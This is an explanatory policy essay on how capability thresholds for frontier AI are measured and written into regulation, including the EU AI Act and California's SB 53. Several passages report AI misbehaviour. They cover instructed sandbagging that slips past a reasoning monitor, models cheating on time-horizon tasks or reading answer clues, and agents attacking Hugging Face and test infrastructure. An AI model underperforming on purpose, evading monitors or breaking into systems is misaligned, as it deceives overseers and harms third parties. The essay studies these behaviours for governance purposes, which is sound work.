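The wording also doesn't mention parameters, training data or compute. If a small company trained a model on Astra's answers and the model learned to find zero-days in many hardened systems, it would meet the same standard, even if its training compute were far below the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. A system with an entirely new architecture and the same ability would meet it too. OpenAI's policy doesn't bind that company, but a law with the same wording could.

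The drawback of an absolute standard is that the number of models it covers only grows. As an ability becomes cheaper to develop, dozens of ordinary models may gain it, and each would need safeguards because an attacker could use any of them.

### One model, several scores

A fixed standard needs a test, and a model's result depends on how the testers run it. On the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness (the software that connects a model to a test) and 99.9% on the same day with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing long tasks. If a law had set its threshold at 80%, the choice of harness would have determined whether the law covered Astra.

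Which score to use depends on the purpose. A regulator who wants to rank models needs to test them all with the same harness, so 62.7% is the better figure. For a dangerous ability, the higher score is usually more relevant, because an attacker will use whatever software works best. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound, since other prompts, longer runs or further training could bring out more. Ziosi and colleagues also note that a frontier system's capabilities depend on prompting and its connected tools.

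Scoring rules can matter even more. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. Sol would have exceeded a threshold of 40 hours, a working week, under two of these three methods.

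For most abilities, cheating should count as failure, since a model that finds the answer key hasn't done the task. It is less clear whether this should apply to cyberattacks. When Astra used a flaw it recalled from 2024 instead of the assigned one, it still gained control of the program, and a real intruder wouldn't care which flaw worked. ExploitGym, another of OpenAI's cyber tests, gives credit only for exploiting the intended flaw. This is sensible for measuring skill with a particular flaw, but it could underestimate the danger.

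Refusals cause a similar problem, as the table of biology tests shows. The test of practical knowledge has 60 questions and a threshold of 80%. Astra answered 38 correctly and declined to answer 16 fully. It scores 63% if refusals count as wrong and 90% if they count as right. SecureBio, a non-profit that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its scores, which would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. OpenAI counts refusals as right to get a conservative upper estimate. That makes sense, because refusals reflect how the developer trained the model to behave rather than what it knows, and someone may later find a way around them.

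### Tests that models recognise or exhaust

A model might recognise a test and deliberately do badly on it, which is known as sandbagging. OpenAI instructed Astra to do this on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 85% to 69%. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate wrong answers, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably.

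Astra did this only when told to, so the experiment doesn't show that it hid anything in the real assessments. But a margin set to allow for bad luck and better tools would be too small for a model that did. A 16-point fall would have taken Astra's score on the test of practical knowledge from 90% to 74%, below the threshold. Anthropic acknowledges the same weakness in its own risk assessment, noting that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

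Models also pick up clues that the testers didn't mean to give. In an older protein test, the model had to identify which of five candidates would bind to a target. OpenAI didn't reveal that exactly one was right, but some early versions of its models inferred this from a variable whose name included "single_true". The company has retired the test.

Other tests stop being useful because models get nearly everything right. A saturated test can still show that a model is above a threshold, but it can't show how far above, and it can't rule out that the model has reached the next level. OpenAI has dropped the two tests it used for the High level in cyber, and may drop two of its four High tests for biology. *Section 2*, a set of notes on Anthropic's evaluations, reports that Claude Mythos Preview saturated many concrete tests, so the company's conclusion that catastrophic risks remained low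 involved judgement calls. Experts can make such calls well, but those calls are much harder for outsiders to check than a score.

### Unforeseen dangers and late results

A developer tests only for the dangers it has listed. Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, and that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature.

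In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking ExploitGym, although no criminal had asked them to. OpenAI then built a test that gives a model the chance to attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving its task. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried to do so in 56% of the runs, while Astra never did. This is a good result for Astra, but OpenAI wrote the test after the harm had happened, and a model that behaves well in it could still fail in a way nobody has thought of.

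The incident also shows that a capability test can come too late, because the danger began before release. Astra was not involved, but it already existed by the time OpenAI concluded that it might be Critical. A thief could have stolen it, and it could have done damage during the company's own tests. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and restarted its largest run only on 28 August, after tightening security. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the same concern about risks during internal development and testing.

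A company can reduce the delay by testing unfinished versions at regular intervals. The intervals have to be short if abilities improve quickly, and every test takes staff time. But even frequent tests can't cover any training done before the first test.

### Comparators inside the standard

These standards are all less absolute than a limit on lead in toys, because they refer to people. OpenAI's High level for biology refers to novices and its Critical level to experts, while Anthropic's CB-2 compares a model with world-leading specialists. The thresholds in the table are also based on people. For example, the 31% threshold in virology is roughly the 80th percentile of the scores of 36 experts.

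Anthropic's threshold for AI research includes a comparison with a past rate of progress. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 was still far from being able to replace its research staff, and that internal measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling of the pace of development.

These comparators don't move the threshold as long as their date is fixed. The virologists took their test once, so the 31% figure stays the same however good the next model is. The threshold would move if the company repeated the measurement under new conditions. If it tested virologists again in 2028, let them use the latest AI models, and found that the 80th percentile now scored 70%, Astra's unchanged score of 63% would fall below the threshold.

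The same choice arises with the pace of research. Suppose a laboratory made 100 units of progress in 2025 and AI raises its annual progress by half every year.

| Year | Progress | Compared with 2025 | Compared with the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 100 | 1.0 | – |
| 2026 | 150 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2027 | 225 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 2028 | 338 | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| 2029 | 506 | 5.1 | 1.5 |

The laboratory's research passes a twofold speed threshold in 2027 if the baseline is 2025, and by 2029 it is five times as fast as in 2025. But its speed never doubles from one year to the next, so it would never pass a twofold threshold measured against the previous year. A developer should therefore state which year it uses as the baseline.

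Using a fixed date also makes it harder over time to attribute a doubling in pace to AI. The company must estimate how fast its staff would have worked without AI, and each year fewer of them remember how to work that way. The company should record the old pace now, along with the method it used to measure it.

Some words in an absolute standard hide a comparison that changes over time. Whether a system is "hardened" depends on the defences of the day, so a browser that qualifies in 2026 may not in 2030. "Novel" changes too, because once someone publishes the design of a new weapon, it is a known weapon, and help with making it would fall under CB-1. The weapon is just as dangerous after this reclassification, and more people can now try to build it.

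### When defences improve

Better defences can make the same ability less dangerous. If software maintainers fix the flaws that models like Astra can find, Astra may be unable to break into hardened systems a few years from now. Koessler and colleagues warned in 2024 that companies mostly considered whether an ability could cause great harm, not how likely that harm was, so their thresholds could become too strict once society had improved its defences.

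A company has a much stronger case for relaxing its safeguards when good defences reduce the harm than when a rival has released a similar system, because the rival's release only gives attackers another tool.

In the water example, suppose the companies install manual valves, so that half of all successful intrusions no longer interrupt the supply. The tolerated risk stays at one shutdown every ten years, but the limit on the success rate doubles. With one attempt every five years, the limit rises from 50% to 100%, so no model could exceed it. With two attempts a year, it rises only from 5% to 10%. The valves could therefore justify dropping the safeguards altogether or hardly relaxing them, depending on how often attackers try, which nobody knows well.

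Defences also spread unevenly. OpenAI is reporting the two zero-days from its V8 test to the maintainers and plans to give more defenders access to Astra's advanced abilities, which should help fix many vulnerabilities. But a patch protects only those who install it, and a hospital may run the same old software for ten years. Protection against a new pathogen can take far longer to reach everyone than a software update.

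A developer that wants to relax Astra's safeguards in 2029 should therefore have to repeat the attacks on the software that hospitals and water companies are running that year, not only on the newest version.

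## Combining an early filter with a functional test

Testing a model as thoroughly as OpenAI tested Astra takes specialists, time and a finished model, so no regulator could do it for every model. A regulator can instead use a simpler measure to choose which models to test, then base the developers' obligations on the results. Heim and Koessler recommend this order, with a compute threshold first and capability thresholds second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, also treats training compute as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny".

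The US Environmental Protection Agency already works this way. Heim and Koessler report that in its ecological risk assessments, the agency first checks whether contaminants exceed a set concentration and does a thorough assessment only if they do.

Some safeguards, such as protection against theft, have to be in place before test results are available. Heim and Koessler would let the compute threshold trigger a few of these, as long as the developer can drop them if the model turns out to be harmless.

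### Three awkward systems

Suppose a regulator adopts the water-company test, in which a model attempts 40 break-ins, and requires safeguards if at least eight succeed. The regulator is also considering two thresholds that are easier to check. One is training compute above 10^25 FLOP, and the other is a score within 10 points of the leading model's 80 on general benchmarks.

The first of three new models, Pelican, is a large general model that took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, but it scores only 55 and breaks into the network once. Wren is a small model that took 2 × 10^23 FLOP to distill from a leading one. It scores 62 and breaks in 14 times. Curlew has a new architecture and took 10^24 FLOP to train. It scores 74 but breaks in only five times, because the testers' software was written for ordinary language models. With software suited to its design, it would break in 15 times.

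| System | Dangerous? | Compute above 10^25 | Within 10 points of the leader | Eight or more break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pelican (large, unremarkable) | No | Covered (wrong) | Not covered | Not covered |
| Wren (small, distilled) | Yes | Not covered (wrong) | Not covered (wrong) | Covered |
| Curlew (new architecture) | Yes | Not covered (wrong) | Covered | Not covered (wrong) |

The examples were chosen to be awkward, and all three thresholds would cover a large, leading model that broke in 30 times. The compute threshold misclassifies every example, but its mistake about Pelican does little harm if crossing it leads only to a test, because Pelican would do badly on the test and face no further restrictions.

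If compute is the only criterion for selecting models to test, Wren and Curlew will never be tested. If the regulator also examines any model close to the leader, it will examine Curlew, and testers who know that the design is unfamiliar can write better software for it. The regulator would still need a third criterion to select Wren.

### What a filter loses

When a filter and a test work in series, the share of dangerous models they find is the product of two shares. If the filter selects 80% of dangerous models and the test detects 90% of those it examines, together they find

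0.8 × 0.9 = 72%

Improving the functional test helps only a little. Two independent tests that each detect 90% would together detect 99%, which would raise the overall detection rate to 79%. Even a perfect test would raise it only to 80%, because the early filter keeps the other 20% from being tested.

A second trigger for examination does more. If it picks up half of the dangerous models that the filter missed, 90% of them reach the test, and the total rises to

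0.9 × 0.9 = 81%

The burden of this approach depends on how many harmless models the triggers select. Suppose developers release 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous. The filter selects 10% of the 900 harmless models, the second trigger selects another 60, and the test wrongly flags one in ten of the harmless models tested.

| Design | Models examined | Dangerous models found | Harmless models flagged |
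|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, then test | 170 | 72 | 9 |
| Filter or second trigger, then test | 240 | 81 | 15 |
| Test every model | 1,000 | 90 | 90 |

Adding the second trigger finds nine more dangerous models and takes 70 more examinations. Testing all the remaining models would find another nine but take 760 more examinations. These figures are invented, and the second trigger may do less well in practice because the models it recovers tend to be unusual and therefore harder to test. If the test detected only 70% of them, the share of dangerous models found would be 79% instead of 81%.

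A regulator could also lower the filter's threshold and add a short screening test before the full one. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes a similar 2024 proposal, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. Developers of models with less compute would have had to register them and run benchmarks, while developers of larger ones would have needed a safety plan and a permit before training. If the lower filter selected 95% of dangerous models, the screening test passed on 90% of those, and the full test caught 90% of the ones that reached it, the process would find 77% of all dangerous models. That beats the simple filter, but each extra stage misses some of the dangerous models that the previous one selected.

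### The EU's procedure

The EU's AI Act combines a filter with a way to contest it and a second route to classifying a model as posing systemic risk. The filter is the presumption that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities and so poses systemic risk. *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets this condition or the provider learns that it will.

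When notifying the Commission, the provider may argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. Under the Commission's guidelines, this argument should rest on the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The provider bears the burden of proof. If it fails to substantiate its argument, the Commission must reject it and the model counts as posing systemic risk.

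The developer of a model like Pelican has to notify the Commission when it knows that the training run will cross the threshold, usually before training starts. At that point it can offer only forecasts of the model's capabilities. Poor test results would make a much stronger case, but they come later, and the article itself mentions only arguments submitted with the notification. It also sets no deadline for the Commission's answer. Brundage and colleagues suggest that technically knowledgeable regulators could be given the power to grant exemptions quickly, which would suit such a developer better.

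The rebuttal isn't quite a functional test either. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so a provider will naturally argue that its model is far behind them. That argument is fair for Pelican, but a model with the same general score that broke into the water network 14 times could make it too. The Commission might well reject the argument, because the provider has to show that its model poses no systemic risk, and a low rank doesn't prove that. Functional tests come later, when the provider has to evaluate a model that has been classified as posing systemic risk. Before the EU's Code of Practice existed, Heim and Koessler argued that it should let the results of those tests determine which safeguards a provider needs.

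The Commission can also classify a model below 10^25 FLOP by designation, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those the main rule covers. The panel can issue an alert when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk or meets the conditions for classification, according to the European Commission's *Article 90* page. The Commission must consider the criteria in the Act's Annex XIII, which Bommasani and colleagues summarise as including the number of parameters, the size of the data set, the cost of training, test results and the number of users. The Commission adds that autonomy or the use of tools can be decisive for models that run AI agents.

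These criteria could fit Wren, since a model that attacks a network without help is unusually autonomous. But someone has to notice Wren first, and its developer has no reason to notify the Commission because the model is below the compute threshold and well behind the leading models. The calculation assumed that the second trigger would catch half of the missed models. In the EU, the number caught will depend on how many the Commission and the panel have the staff to find.

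Designation also applies only to general-purpose models, so the Commission could not designate a specialized tool, however dangerous. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool that researchers repurposed to look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic. In under six hours it found tens of thousands of candidates, some known agents and others new compounds that might be just as deadly.

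A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation after six months if it has "objective, detailed and new reasons", and again six months after each refusal. Article 52 doesn't give the same right to a provider whose rebuttal has failed.

The Commission can also change the filter by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, it must amend the compute figure and add benchmarks or indicators when necessary to "reflect the state of the art". It can update the criteria in Annex XIII in the same way. But neither power lets it change the definition of high-impact capabilities. If it added a break-in test as an indicator, for example, the definition would still compare the model with the most advanced ones.

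The Commission has made little visible use of these powers. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still has the original figure of 10^25. No designation or successful rebuttal seems to have become public. A successful rebuttal could easily go unnoticed, because the Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, and a model that escaped classification would not be on it.

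### Scores, users and revenue

Bommasani and colleagues recommend that lawmakers who want a second trigger start from the purpose of the rule. A legislature that wants to spare start-ups could use revenue, one that fears misuse of a particular ability could test for it, and one that fears large-scale disruption could count users. They then consider when a trigger can be measured, how hard it is to measure and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria give roughly the following results for four common triggers.

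| Trigger | When it is available | Can outsiders check it? | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Partly, from cloud companies' records | A small distilled model |
| Benchmark score | After training | Yes, if they have access to the model | A danger that nobody tested for |
| Number of users | After release | Hardly, for open-weight models | A dangerous model with few users |
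| Developer's revenue | Before training | Yes, if the company has audited accounts | A capable model from a small company |

Researchers disagree about whether training compute or capabilities are easier for outsiders to verify. Bommasani and colleagues point out that outsiders can repeat an evaluation, while checking compute may require monitoring the developer's computers. Heim and Koessler consider capabilities much harder to verify than compute. The stage of development probably explains most of the disagreement. Before release, a cloud company's records may be the only independent evidence, but after release anyone can rerun a public benchmark.

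The number of users matters for a different kind of harm. In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) define a model's reach as the number of people who interact with it directly. They are mainly concerned with biases. If a chatbot slightly favours one side whenever people ask about a political question, each answer has little effect, but millions of answers could shift public opinion, even if the model isn't especially capable. They think such harms are less severe than the worst misuse of a frontier model, but almost certainly happening already.

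Annex XIII presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to it. This is only one of the criteria for designation, so it doesn't classify the model automatically. Röttger and colleagues propose that providers above certain sizes report their monthly user numbers to the authority. But a user count would be a poor way to find Wren, because a single criminal gang is enough to attack a water company. It would also select a popular but weak chatbot for tests of hacking ability when the regulator should be testing it for bias. Röttger and colleagues observe that regulators need different methods to detect and reduce these two kinds of risk.

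### Rules for whole companies

Some triggers select developers rather than models. Bommasani and colleagues are wary of using general measures of company size for this. DeepSeek showed that a small company can produce an influential model, and even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI could look small by headcount. A huge company in another industry might be covered by the same threshold just for trying out AI in one department.

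California's SB 53 combines a revenue test with a compute threshold, so it doesn't cover a supermarket chain that merely uses AI. But a start-up with $20 million in revenue and a model as capable as the leading developer's has only the law's lighter duties. That may be fair to the start-up, which can't afford a large compliance department, but its small revenue doesn't make the model less useful to an attacker.

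A company-wide rule can cover risks that no single model's test would reveal. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's internal use of AI, its information security and how it makes safety decisions, because a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Someone can also split a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces across several accounts. Testers who examine only the model would not see this, but an auditor could check whether the company looks for such patterns.

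A company-wide rule could cover Wren too, if the company that trained the larger model also distilled Wren from it. The company would already be covered because of the larger model, and the rule could require it to assess everything it releases. But if a separate start-up had trained Wren on the larger model's published answers, neither the start-up's revenue nor its compute would trigger the rule. A regulator that uses company size therefore still needs the power to designate individual models.

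### Keeping the line current

Legislatures can review a threshold on fixed dates, let an agency change it, or write a formula that changes it automatically. If the compute needed for a dangerous ability fell by two-thirds every year, a threshold that was right at one review would be three times too high after a year and 27 times too high after three. Heim and Koessler think regulators should check whether a threshold needs updating at least every couple of months.

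An agency can act faster than a legislature, but its procedures also take time. After the Commission adopts a delegated act, the European Parliament and the Council of the EU normally have three months to object, and either can extend this to six. The compute needed for the ability would fall by about 24% in three months and 42% in six. These errors are small compared with the error from leaving a threshold unchanged for years, so whether the Commission decides to act matters much more than how long the procedure takes.

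An agency's power also lasts only as long as its legal basis. President Biden's executive order required the commerce secretary to update its compute thresholds regularly, but the order lasted less than 15 months. A threshold set by statute is harder to abolish but also harder to update.

Automatic indexing avoids the wait for a decision. If the threshold is indexed to the largest training run, developers can't calculate it without knowing their rivals' secrets, but other formulas don't require that information. A law could state that its threshold of 10^25 FLOP will fall threefold each year, so that every developer could calculate the 2029 figure today. The right rate is hard to choose, however. If the compute needed for the ability fell sixfold each year, the threshold would be four times too high after two years. If the compute needed only halved each year, the threshold would be less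 than half the right level after two years and would cover many harmless models.

A dollar threshold is also a kind of index, though it moves in the opposite direction. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have set a threshold of $100 million in training costs. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, that sum buys about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, it will buy 5.7 × 10^26 in 2028. A rising threshold protects small developers from a rule meant for large ones, but it lets increasingly capable models go unexamined.

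Heim and Koessler would let regulators correct even a threshold set automatically by a formula, because a formula can't account for later findings about which models are dangerous. It also can't replace training compute with another measure if compute stops being a useful guide.

Developers have a reasonable objection to frequent changes in a compute threshold. Suppose a company plans a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP because it can't afford the duties that apply above 10^25. If the Commission lowers the threshold to 5 × 10^24 halfway through the run, the company faces those duties after spending much of its budget. The objection is strongest when the duties are expensive. If the company only had to notify the regulator and run a short screening test, a sudden change would cost it little, and the regulator could revise the threshold often.

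For more expensive duties, a new figure could apply only to training runs that start at least three months after its publication. Some dangerous models would then be trained under the old figure, but the regulator could designate those individually without waiting for the new figure to take effect.
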